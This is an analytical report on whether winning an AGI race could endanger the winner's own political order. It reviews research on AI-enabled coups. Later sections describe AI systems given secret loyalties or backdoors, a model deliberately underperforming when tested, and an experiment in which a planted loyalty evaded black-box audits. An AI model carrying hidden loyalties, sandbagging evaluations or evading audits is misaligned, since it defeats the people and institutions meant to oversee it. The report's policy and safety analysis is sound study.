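# Could Winning an AGI Race Endanger the Winner's Own Political Order?

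## The claim, the terms and the state of the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Many American politicians and technology executives believe the United States must build these systems before China does, because an authoritarian state with a monopoly on superintelligence could dominate the rest of the world. Racing means that a state tries to build them before its rivals and accepts less caution and openness in exchange for speed. Opponents of racing mostly warn that it could start a war or produce an AI that nobody can control, while a smaller group of writers worries about what happens inside the country that wins.

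The claim is that a state can win the race, keep its AI perfectly obedient, face no foreign invasion, and still lose its political order, meaning the rules and institutions that decide who may use state power and who can stop them. The state would lose it to whoever commands the AI, who could be a president, the head of a security agency, the management of an AI company or a few engineers with access to the system. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system strong enough to defeat a foreign superpower would give the few people in charge of it a similar advantage over their compatriots.

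### How this differs from war and from rogue AI

In this argument, a controlled AI is one that does what its operators tell it to do, even if they hold their position unlawfully or answer to no one. Solving the technical problem of control therefore doesn't reduce the domestic danger, and may increase it, because a usurper has more use for an AI that reliably obeys.

Katzke and Futerman treat the three dangers as successive barriers. A racing state must first avoid a war with rivals who fear its project, then keep control of the system it builds, and then survive the concentration of power that comes with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also distinguish the misuse of an obedient AGI from preventive war and from takeover by a disobedient one. They point out that these risks rest on different assumptions, so a reader who finds one of them far-fetched, such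 as takeover, has little reason to dismiss the others.

The domestic danger gets less attention than the other dangers of an AGI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three risks: losing the race, triggering a war and losing control of the AI. It mentions only in passing that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

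### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

Political orders break down in several ways, and the differences matter for the statistics below.

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by people inside the state or its armed forces to unseat the sitting executive. This definition closely follows Powell and Thyne (2026), political scientists who keep a running list of coups and count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In Niger in July 2023, for example, the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum and its commander took over the country. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added another attempt there, dated 29 August 2026.

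In a self-coup, a leader who lawfully holds office seizes powers that the law does not give them. Peru's president Alberto Fujimori did this in April 1992, when he shut down Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. Because Fujimori was the sitting executive, the episode falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup.

Democratic backsliding is slower than a coup, and no single step need look like one. Those in power weaken elections, courts and other limits on themselves, often by legal means. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary used its two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution, change the electoral rules and fill the constitutional court with judges it chose.

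### How often coups happen

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, listed 457 coup attempts, of which about half succeeded. Only 2.6% took place in Europe, or roughly a dozen in sixty years. By 2024 their list had grown to 491 attempts, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a draft academic study that draws on it, reports that 245 of them removed a leader. The same period covers more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there was about one attempt per country every 25 years, or a 4% chance in a given year. Powell and Thyne warned in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming, so these totals will change.

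The University of Illinois's Cline Center includes more kinds of event than Powell and Thyne do. Its *Coup d'État Project* covers 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Without the conspiracies, the success rate is a little over half, still close to Powell and Thyne's. Coups have also become less common. In the 1970s, plotters made about a dozen attempts a year worldwide, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

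The 4% is an average over very different countries, and it is far too high for a country like Denmark. Bolivia had 23 coup attempts in the Powell and Thyne data. Bolivia and ten other countries, including Argentina, Sudan, Haiti and Thailand, account for almost a third of the world total. An LSE student project, *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, reports that more than 90% of coups happened under non-democratic governments. The large number of undemocratic governments during the Cold War explains only part of that share.

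Old, rich democracies have so few coups partly because ambitious people have a legal route to power. A party that loses an election can win the next one, so it has less reason to risk prison by attempting a coup. Power is also spread across courts, legislatures, regional governments, ministries and private media, and no plotter can capture all of them in a night. An officer who considers joining a coup also has to guess what the other officers will do, and in a country where nobody alive remembers a successful coup, the safe guess is that they will stay out.

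Wealth itself is a less certain cause than it may seem. The LSE students found that growth, inflation and poverty were fairly weak predictors on their own. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, an economics working paper, tested about a hundred proposed causes of coups in more than three million variations of a statistical model. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were consistently linked to coups, so the two studies disagree about growth. The finding on earlier coups fits the point about expectations, because a long record without coups seems to help a country avoid them.

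The record of the rich democracies is not completely clean, though. The storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 failed, but the Cline Center classifies it as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup", its word for a self-coup.

For a country like the United States, a sensible starting estimate of the chance of a successful coup in any given year is well below the world average and probably close to zero. But these datasets don't measure how often backsliding occurs, which is arguably the likelier way for an established democracy to fail. Every case in them also dates from a time when anyone who wanted to take over a state needed a great many people to go along.

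### Why rulers have needed many people

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German official, and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin with a brigade and met almost no armed resistance. But ministry staff would not carry out Kapp's instructions, the central bank would not hand over money, and a general strike cut off transport, water and power. Kapp gave up after four days.

Kapp's problem was an extreme version of one that every ruler has. A president cannot personally arrest opponents, read their mail, collect taxes or keep the electricity running. Soldiers, clerks and technicians do these things, and each of them can refuse, stall, leak to a newspaper or resign. Most of them usually obey, even under terrible governments. But a ruler who needs their work has to keep enough of them willing, and that limits what the ruler can order. Constitutional limits also depend on their cooperation. A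 court ruling stops a president because officials and officers choose to follow the court.

AI matters here because it could do that work in place of people. If software took over the jobs of intelligence analysts, drone pilots, censors and system administrators, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation. Software is also easy to copy, so a small group could run a very large AI staff, which would refuse an illegal order only if someone had trained it to. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would have to hold to moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that a country wants its soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This requirement goes well beyond control in the engineers' sense and partly conflicts with it, since an AI that can refuse a usurper can also refuse a lawful commander.

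To seize power with AI, a usurper needs to replace only the people whose refusal would have stopped the plan, whether the plan is a coup, a self-coup or something quieter that relies on an AI secretly built to serve one person. The danger therefore doesn't depend on AI replacing everybody, which it is nowhere near doing. Data centres need technicians and guards, and in most armies people still do most of the fighting. How many people a usurper would have to replace in a modern state, and which ones, is an open question. The danger is some way off if the answer is tens of thousands of infantry, but it could be a lot closer if a few hundred people who run communications, surveillance and payments would be enough. These people could be replaced without anyone intending that result, because ministries and armies automate for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed, and each step removes some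 people who might have said no.

### The race in December 2026

The clearest official call to race came in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. Congress created this bipartisan body in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. On 19 November 2024 the Commission urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that this was the top of 32 recommendations. The Commission defined AGI strictly, as systems that match or beat people in *all* cognitive domains.

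Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commissioners stressed partnerships between government and companies but gave no specific investment strategy for their proposal. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day. The Commission can only advise, and Katzke and Futerman judged a month later that the idea had not yet had much influence on US military and industrial policy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, devotes its AI chapter to China's bid to control every layer of the technology, from chips to finished models.

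Talk of winning the AI race has become routine in Washington. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan, and Rendall and colleagues quote the president: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a June congressional hearing, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead.

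In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts to keep America leading the world in "Super Intelligence", as reported in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Days earlier, he had signed an order directing the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Creation of ‘Super Intelligence Task Force’*. The official term now covers even simple AI such as spam filters, so the task force's name doesn't imply a state project to build ASI.

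The United States only partly fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of a state racing to AGI, which is one whose main motive in AI policy is to get there first. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. The Trump administration fits the description fairly well on domestic rules, having promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers", but badly on slowing competitors. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, even letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. They also report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few think it has already arrived, so the race's end point is unclear.

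It is more doubtful that China is racing toward AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI as a powerful tool. The Commission's own paper, *Two Loops* (2026), also places much of China's advantage in the real economy, where factories that use AI produce industrial data that helps improve the technology. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

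Some evidence points the other way, though it is more about how close China is than about what China wants. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now perform near the frontier at a low price. The committee also found that much of this apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A country that copies the leader can stay close behind without having decided to race for superintelligence, but it could quickly decide to race from that position. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "in public".

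How much the uncertainty about China matters depends on what winning is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of these numbers matters. A state with these preferences does better by racing whatever its rival does, so doubts about China would not change its choice. But suppose a country that wins alone may lose its constitution, and that this risk lowers the 4 to below 3. Holding back is then the best response to a rival that holds back, so Washington has a strong reason to find out what Beijing is really doing.

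The danger at home exists even if there is no race, because a government that wrongly believes it is in one can still build its AI in a hurry, in secret and under the command of very few people.

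## The Manhattan Trap paper: why a controlled superintelligence could still end the winner's democracy

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* as an internal critique of the case for racing. They grant the racers' assumptions without defending them, and then argue that anyone who holds those assumptions should be afraid of winning. Their argument about democracy has four steps:

1. The first state to build a superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any rival state or coalition at acceptable cost.
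2. A small number of people control the system.
3. Whatever can defeat foreign armies can also defeat opposition at home.
4. Democracy then survives only if those few people choose to leave it alone.

The argument starts with a prediction made by proponents of the race, that superintelligence would give its owners decisive power over their rivals. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the owners of superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over everyone else, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". For the prediction to come true, AI capabilities would have to jump very quickly, because rivals could otherwise catch up or attack the project while it was still weak. The system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a victory isn't decisive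 if the enemy can still destroy the winner's cities.

Supporters of racing can't easily give up the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Without it, a Chinese lead in AI would be unwelcome but survivable, and the case for a crash programme would be much weaker. But the argument won't persuade people who never made that assumption.

Katzke and Futerman give too little attention to the second step of their argument, that control would fall to one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment. Nothing in the technology requires this, and how many people share control is partly a design choice. The US military already makes two people act together to launch a nuclear missile. An AI project could likewise let one body hold the model, another run the data centres and a third approve sensitive orders.

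Katzke and Futerman (2025) explain the last two steps in a shorter article, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. They argue that the people in control of a superintelligence would outmatch the army, the intelligence agencies and the police, that Congress could not meaningfully oversee them, and that courts could not enforce rulings against them. They cite James Madison's principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", which works only if the ambitious people are fairly evenly matched.

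Even if the first controllers were decent people, a corrupt successor or a hacker could take over the system they had built. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call such a sudden seizure a "snap coup" and suggest that an engineer or an outside attacker could prepare one by planting a backdoor, a hidden way to command the system.

### Haste and secrecy

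Katzke and Futerman's second argument applies even if engineers find a way to make superintelligence compatible with democracy. A project in a race would have to work fast, in secret and without public input. A few managers under time pressure would therefore settle constitutional questions: whose orders the system obeys, which orders it refuses and who may change those rules.

This argument also supports the weak second step. A project could divide control among several bodies, but each extra body slows decisions and adds people who might leak information, so a racing state has reasons to involve few people.

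The claim about secrecy is consistent with Katzke and Futerman's claim elsewhere in the paper that foreign governments would easily spot a superintelligence project from its data centres and power use. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show who gives orders inside, so Beijing might know more about the size of an American project than Congress knows about its chain of command.

The original Manhattan Project was rushed and secret, but it eventually came under democratic control. The Roosevelt administration hid it from the public and from nearly all of Congress. After the war Congress debated atomic energy openly, and in January 1947 a civilian commission took over the programme from the army. This was possible because the officers and scientists who had built the bomb had no way to refuse. Katzke and Futerman say that with superintelligence the public would learn the full implications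 "too late". That is true only if the third step holds and the project's leaders could defy Congress.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

The domestic danger also changes states' incentives to race. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, a state scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, and 0 for losing the race. If the rival holds back, a large enough risk to the winner's constitution makes holding back the better choice. That risk must exceed 25% if losing the constitution is as bad as losing the race. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice, because even a risky chance of victory is better than certain defeat.

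Katzke and Futerman call this kind of game a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back, but will do so only if it trusts the other to do the same. They also count the dangers of war and loss of control, so the domestic danger does not have to reach 25% by itself. The table below uses their numbers, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
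| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the row player's payoff is read first, as is conventional, the paper's table reverses the payoffs for the two outcomes in which one state races and the other holds back. The state that held back would get 2 points and the racer 0. Holding back would then beat racing whatever the rival did (10 points against 0, or 2 against 1), so neither side would need to trust the other, which contradicts the paper's text. This looks like a slip, and the argument still holds despite it.

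The corrected numbers show how much trust the two sides need. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that an agreement could survive even if inspections were far from perfect. But the threshold is low because they assigned 10 points to mutual restraint. If the domestic danger instead halved both payoffs from racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, holding back would be better for the United States only if China was more likely than not to hold back too.

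The domestic danger belongs in the table only if the people making the decision care about the constitution or fear that somebody else will command the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put their own survival first, an idea from defensive realism, a theory of international relations. That theory focuses on foreign enemies, and by its standard the United States would survive a self-coup. A president who expected to command the superintelligence might even count the end of congressional oversight as a gain.

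In one of the paper's examples, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, which it considers equally bad. Katzke and Futerman say that a realist state would go ahead. Adding a 15% chance that insiders use a successfully controlled system to take over the country raises the total risk of going ahead to 23.5%. A government that thinks a takeover at home is as bad as defeat abroad would then stop, while one that ignores the domestic risk would still go ahead.

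The danger to the winner's political order may not deter China, because an authoritarian system "pays no domestic price" for concentrating power, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026). If Beijing saw no danger in winning, it would still face a prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever Washington did. Washington's best reply would then be to race too, so the risk to American democracy would make the outcome worse without stopping the race.

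The Bulletin's claim is too strong, because China's rulers have a good deal to lose, although its citizens may have few political freedoms left. Coups happen mostly under non-democratic governments, and a party leader has good reason to fear the official who runs the superintelligence. China's leaders could therefore see winning as a domestic risk, even if they would never describe it as a threat to democracy.

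### Could any state hold this power safely?

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a better-run project would solve the problem. They cite *Bounding Power ~ ∞* (2024), an essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh on superintelligence and republicanism, an old tradition of protecting the public by dividing and limiting power. Katzke and Futerman write that a superintelligence would be such a great source of power that effective bounds on it "seem incredible". If so, the best anyone could hope for might be an enlightened despot.

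Deudney had set out the underlying theory in an earlier book, *Bounding Power*, which Inoguchi (2008) placed in a revival of classical political theory. The theory holds that people need protection both from armed outsiders and from any ruler strong enough to keep the outsiders away. Madison similarly warned in 1787 that defences against foreign danger had always become instruments of tyranny at home. The American founders distrusted large standing armies for this reason.

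The United States has kept a very large standing military since the Second World War and has never had a military coup. This is good evidence that a republic can survive alongside a force strong enough to overthrow it. But a general who wanted to seize Washington would need the cooperation of many of the military's more than one million members, while the commander of a superintelligence might not need many people to cooperate.

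In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) expects AGI to absorb power, whereas racing governments assume it will give power to whoever owns it. He thinks no commander would stay in charge for long, and compares the situation to that of a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster. With superintelligence the mismatch would be much worse, like "a fern controlling General Motors", and a company bylaw requiring obedience to the fern would not help. Aguirre points out that if humanity loses control, the US government and the Chinese Communist Party also lose control of their countries.

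He adds that no existing institution could house such a project without provoking an attack. Rivals would fear an obedient system just as much as one that was out of control.

In his main argument, Aguirre assumes that control will fail, whereas Katzke and Futerman's domestic argument depends on control working. Together, the arguments imply that a racing government faces trouble whether or not it keeps control. Aguirre also describes a middle case, in which the system's advice is so reliably good that the human in charge just clicks "yes, go ahead". A president in that position would formally hold enormous powers but hardly use them.

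Dickens takes the argument furthest in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*. Dickens describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The president sends soldiers to capture the data centres, and the superintelligence defeats them. Congress orders DARPA to hand the system over, and DARPA refuses. Dickens concludes that dictatorship is the default result whether a democracy or a tyranny wins the race.

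Dickens grants that democracy could survive in two cases. In the first, AI progress is slow and ownership is spread among many. In the second, the superintelligence protects liberal democracy and refuses orders to violate people's rights. The law would have to make developers train it this way, and let outsiders audit the process, while the developers were still too weak to resist. But a system that can't be persuaded to stop defending democracy also can't be corrected if its makers got something wrong. It might even block a change to a better form of government, if people found one.

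The "by default" in this argument depends heavily on the scenario's starting point, when one official already commands an unbeatable system and nobody else has anything comparable. A reply to Dickens on the forum LessWrong, under *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, objects that other officials would probably notice the project getting close and take control of it first. That seems likely if the project takes years, but much less likely if the decisive jump happens within weeks. Stepping in would also pass the problem to those officials, because they would then control the system themselves.

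### What the nuclear monopoly gave America at home

The third step, from victory abroad to dominance at home, is the weakest of the four. The United States was once the only country with a revolutionary weapon, from 1945 until the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. Katzke and Futerman open their article with this monopoly and say it brought America unparalleled influence in the world. That influence had limits, since Stalin still blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but the United States was certainly far stronger abroad than before the war.

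The atomic bomb gave President Truman the power to destroy a foreign city, but he gained almost nothing from it at home. His party lost both houses of Congress in 1946. In 1947 Congress overrode his veto of the Taft–Hartley Act, which restricted trade unions, and approved a constitutional amendment to limit future presidents to two elected terms.

A nuclear bomb is no use for arresting a senator, reading a newspaper editor's mail or collecting taxes. Threatening to drop it on an American city would have been absurd, because it would have destroyed part of the country the ruler wanted to govern. An air crew would also have had to agree to drop it.

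Military superiority has also failed to produce political control abroad. A reader responding to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where American forces far outmatched their opponents but still could not set up a stable government. The reader argues that a ruler needs people to cooperate in order to run a society. Insiders also tend to leak, defect or sabotage when their bosses grab power, and data centres still depend on the surrounding country for electricity and staff.

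So whether a decisive military advantage brings power at home depends largely on what the advantage consists of. Amadori and colleagues list the military capabilities that believers in AI dominance expect, and some would be much more useful at home than others. A perfect missile shield could win a confrontation with China, but it would give a president about as little power over Congress as the atomic bomb gave Truman. Drone swarms, advanced hacking and automated industry would be useful at home as well as abroad.

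AI could differ from the bomb in three ways. First, a government can use it at home, because it can monitor or block people without destroying anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Second, AI is selective. Software could identify the forty officers most likely to resist and cut off their phones and bank accounts, and the rest of the country might barely notice. Third, AI could replace staff, so that leaders would no longer need human supporters for a coup, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues.

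Replacing staff is the most important of the three, because the officers and informers of earlier police states could change their minds. A superintelligence could do most of their office work, but it would need robots for the physical work. The forum reader's point about data centres is a good reason to doubt that a sudden takeover would be as easy as Dickens suggests. The point is weaker if the usurper already runs the government, because the power company will probably keep supplying a federal data centre until somebody gives it a clear reason to stop.

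This suggests that the third step should start from AI's generality. The domestic danger comes from one system being able to do the work of analysts, hackers, planners and administrators, and it doesn't depend on defeating a nuclear power. Congress and the courts have no missiles, so an AI far too weak to overcome China's nuclear deterrent might still be strong enough to help a small group control Washington. Katzke and Futerman tie the danger to a decisive military advantage, but something well short of one could be enough.

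### If the advantage is gradual or shared

Katzke and Futerman think gradual progress would rarely produce a decisive advantage. Losing states would see the result coming and interfere, and the gains would spread across borders as other countries used the technology. A sudden military takeover by the project's controllers would then be less likely, but the race would also be less urgent, because coming second would not mean defeat.

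A slower danger to democracy would remain. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions in the process. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that free societies live in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one too weak. AGI could push them out on either side without a sudden seizure of power. The state could become despotic through better surveillance, or it could lose its authority to companies and other groups with their own AGI.

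Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *Liberalism Forever* that this kind of literature underestimates liberal institutions, since liberal societies have outlasted earlier predictions of crisis. Their argument is much more convincing for gradual change than for a sudden jump, because legislatures, courts and voters usually need years to correct mistakes, and enough power to make the corrections last.

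The danger to democracy also depends on who shares the advantage. If the United States and China had equally strong systems, neither could conquer the other, but each government could still be the only holder of such a system within its country. Parity abroad would not protect its citizens from their own government. America could also be far ahead of every foreign rival while several companies and agencies at home held systems of similar strength, and a usurper would then face opponents with the same tools.

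Dickens's slow escape is a version of this second case. It requires that many people control AI at every stage, and that no new generation be strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Dickens doubts that this will happen, because the best models need supercomputers that few can afford, and because spreading them widely would also arm criminals. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article favours a pluralist system, on the grounds that an authoritarian rival can't copy it without losing control, but accepts that nobody should give a stranger an AI that can help make a pathogen.

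Several well-guarded owners who can check one another would avoid the worst of both problems. A national crash programme would make this arrangement harder, since it would probably pool the leading companies' researchers, chips and models under one management.

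## The Forethought report: how a few insiders could seize power with AI

Katzke and Futerman argue that the people in charge of a superintelligence could take over their own country, but they say little about how those people would do it. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar tried to describe the steps in a report on AI-enabled coups for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. The plotter may be a general, a company boss or a sitting president, so the term also covers self-coups.

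The report's argument needs fewer assumptions than Katzke and Futerman's. It applies even if AI gives the country no decisive military advantage over its rivals and several companies have systems of similar strength. It assumes only that AI can outperform top human experts at the work that matters for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. No system could do all this in April 2025, but the report noted that many researchers and executives expected such AI within five or ten years.

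Forethought identifies three conditions that would make a coup much easier: AI staff that obey only their leader, AI systems with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

### AI staff that obey one person

A head of state is in the best position to acquire an openly loyal AI workforce, because the office already carries the authority to give orders. A senior general could do the same within the armed forces, and a chief executive within a company. Such a workforce removes the usual obstacle to seizing power, which is that people can refuse to cooperate. After the takeover, the new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped.

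Forethought imagines how people could let this happen in the open. In its scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson adds that a president could make a respectable argument for obedient robots, because the president is commander-in-chief and no drone has ever checked whether its orders were legal. Davidson thinks such an army would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

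A company could reach the same point through an ordinary management decision. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a laboratory replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some remaining staff ask for ethical limits as well, but management refuses because the limits would slow the work. Building a hidden loyalty into the next model may well be legal, so the AI would help do it if told to.

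Davidson told AXRP that controlling 10% of an army's machines could be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains how a minority can succeed if everyone else in the army believes it already has. The 10% figure is only an illustration, but if he is right, a partly automated army could already be dangerous. But Singh's theory is about people who are guessing what their colleagues will do, so it would not apply to machines that block a coup whatever anyone else does.

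### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The heads of AI laboratories are best placed to create one because they control how the models are made, but an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try. Secrecy would help these systems pass inspection, since no army would knowingly buy weapons that obey a company's chief executive.

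At present a chief executive would need a lot of help to do this. Davidson told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people work on a leading model, and that some of them might notice tampering and report it. If AI takes over the research, the executive could instruct the AI instead, and no other person would need to know. The corrupted AI would then help build the next model and pass on its loyalty, and a later model might design systems for the armed forces. Even if an army tested those systems carefully when it bought them, the tests would come years too late to catch the original tampering.

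Much of the danger therefore begins with the AI that laboratories use internally, before any government buys it. Companies keep versions of their models that lack the public product's safeguards and will help with almost any request. In 2025, Davidson had the impression that staff at some leading laboratories could access these "helpful-only" models fairly easily and use them without monitoring. He thinks companies should allow their use only for testing.

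He also sees serious obstacles to a company's plot. The company would have to keep the secret for years while its staff and customers examined the model. If anyone kept a copy of the model, a test invented five years later could expose the plot. Because a chatbot wouldn't fly the drones itself, the loyalty would also have to survive in hundreds of specialised military systems, and contractors might inspect the designs with AI of their own. A president who openly demands obedience faces none of these technical problems.

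Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a secret loyalty in several small AI models to see whether auditors could find it. The models behaved normally with most users, but encouraged extremists to commit harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician. Black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers, found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model served. Even then, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than about one attempt in six.

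Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI read samples of the data, and it found planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, although it was less precise at that level.

Davidson had told 80,000 Hours that someone who could try a million inputs would probably discover a hidden agenda in the models of the time. The new results make this look optimistic but don't refute it, because the auditors made only 30 attempts with each technique and ran 20 automated audits of each model at each level of knowledge. The planted loyalty was also far simpler than a coup would require, since the models only influenced users who came to them and planned nothing. Still, an auditor who must rely on conversation seems to be in a weak position. The training data would help a great deal, but a dishonest laboratory has good reason to withhold it.

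### Exclusive access to the best AI

A president who wants to get round the courts has lawyers and strategists, but so does the opposition. Exclusive access to advanced AI would end this rough balance. If a company can run 100 million copies of an expert-level AI, a chief executive who quietly diverts 1% of its computing power has the equivalent of a million people working on a plan to seize power. Executives at AI laboratories would have such access by default, while presidents and military leaders could demand it for national security reasons. This advantage would not depend on the army or the civil service using AI.

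Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. The number of leading projects may fall, because training costs keep rising and because the first company to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Fewer people within each project may also have full access, as companies restrict their most dangerous models and automate the jobs of researchers who used to work with them. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a six-month delay would matter much more if AI were improving several times faster than it is now.

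Outsiders might not know how far behind they were. A laboratory head could keep quiet about a new model's abilities, or have a secretly loyal model do badly on purpose when others test it.

Exclusive access seems less dangerous on its own than combined with loyal AI. Davidson told AXRP that a president would most obviously use exclusive access to get advice on how to put loyal systems into the government and the army. It is also unclear how much brilliant advice would help in politics. Davidson doubts that an AI could talk anyone into anything, because people trust sources they have known for years and don't accept every clever argument.

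### Three routes to power

Davidson told 80,000 Hours about three ways to seize power: taking over the existing armed forces, building a private force, and using elected office to remove the limits on that office's power.

The military route would avoid the need to win over soldiers, but it depends on how far the armed forces have automated. A president or general could exploit a command structure that gives one person too much authority. The head of an AI lab could use military AI that is secretly loyal to them. Anyone with far better hacking tools than the defenders could try to seize or disable the automated forces.

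A private force is the strangest of these ideas. Davidson knows of no private group that has seized a country with a new technology it developed. Fruit companies helped arrange coups in poor countries, but they worked through the local army. Arms manufacturers have never tried to seize a country with their own weapons, partly because they need trained soldiers to use them and partly because governments buy from several suppliers. Davidson argues that AI could remove both obstacles. A company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI might first build a huge robotics industry, with everyone's approval, and convert it to military production only when the government tried to break the company up.

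This route is the most speculative of the three. Factories need land, power and materials, and they take time to build even with excellent planning. The government would also have to overlook the military potential of the largest industrial company in its territory, or be colluding with its owner. Davidson takes the second possibility seriously, because a friendly president could decline to enforce the law against the company.

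The route through elected office has the best historical support. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about forty years when Hugo Chávez won power, and its checks on the executive disappeared over the next two decades. AI would make several stages of this process easier. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader investigate every opponent for minor offences. Software that obeys the leader could also replace officials whose job is to restrain the executive, such as those who run elections. Forethought also draws a comparison with oil states, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies might come to neglect its citizens too.

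But this route is slow, because an amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and only a third of senators face election every two years. Davidson finds it hard to see how a president could quickly gain absolute power legally. A president might instead use early gains to push obedient AI into the army, then finish by the military route. The slow route still deserves attention, because a leader could do a lot of damage with surveillance and selective prosecution long before robot soldiers exist.

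### What a race adds

Most of these dangers would exist without an international race, although a race would make nearly all of them worse.

| | With a race | Without a race |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Governments adopt new systems before anyone has tested them properly | Automated AI research could still widen a small lead quickly |
| **Secrecy** | Security rules keep legislators and outside auditors away | Companies still guard trade secrets and restrict dangerous models |
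| **Concentration** | A government may merge laboratories to pool chips and protect models | High costs still favour a few large companies |
| **Military adoption** | Fear of a rival cuts short the argument about who commands the machines | Armies still automate, but have more time to settle the rules |

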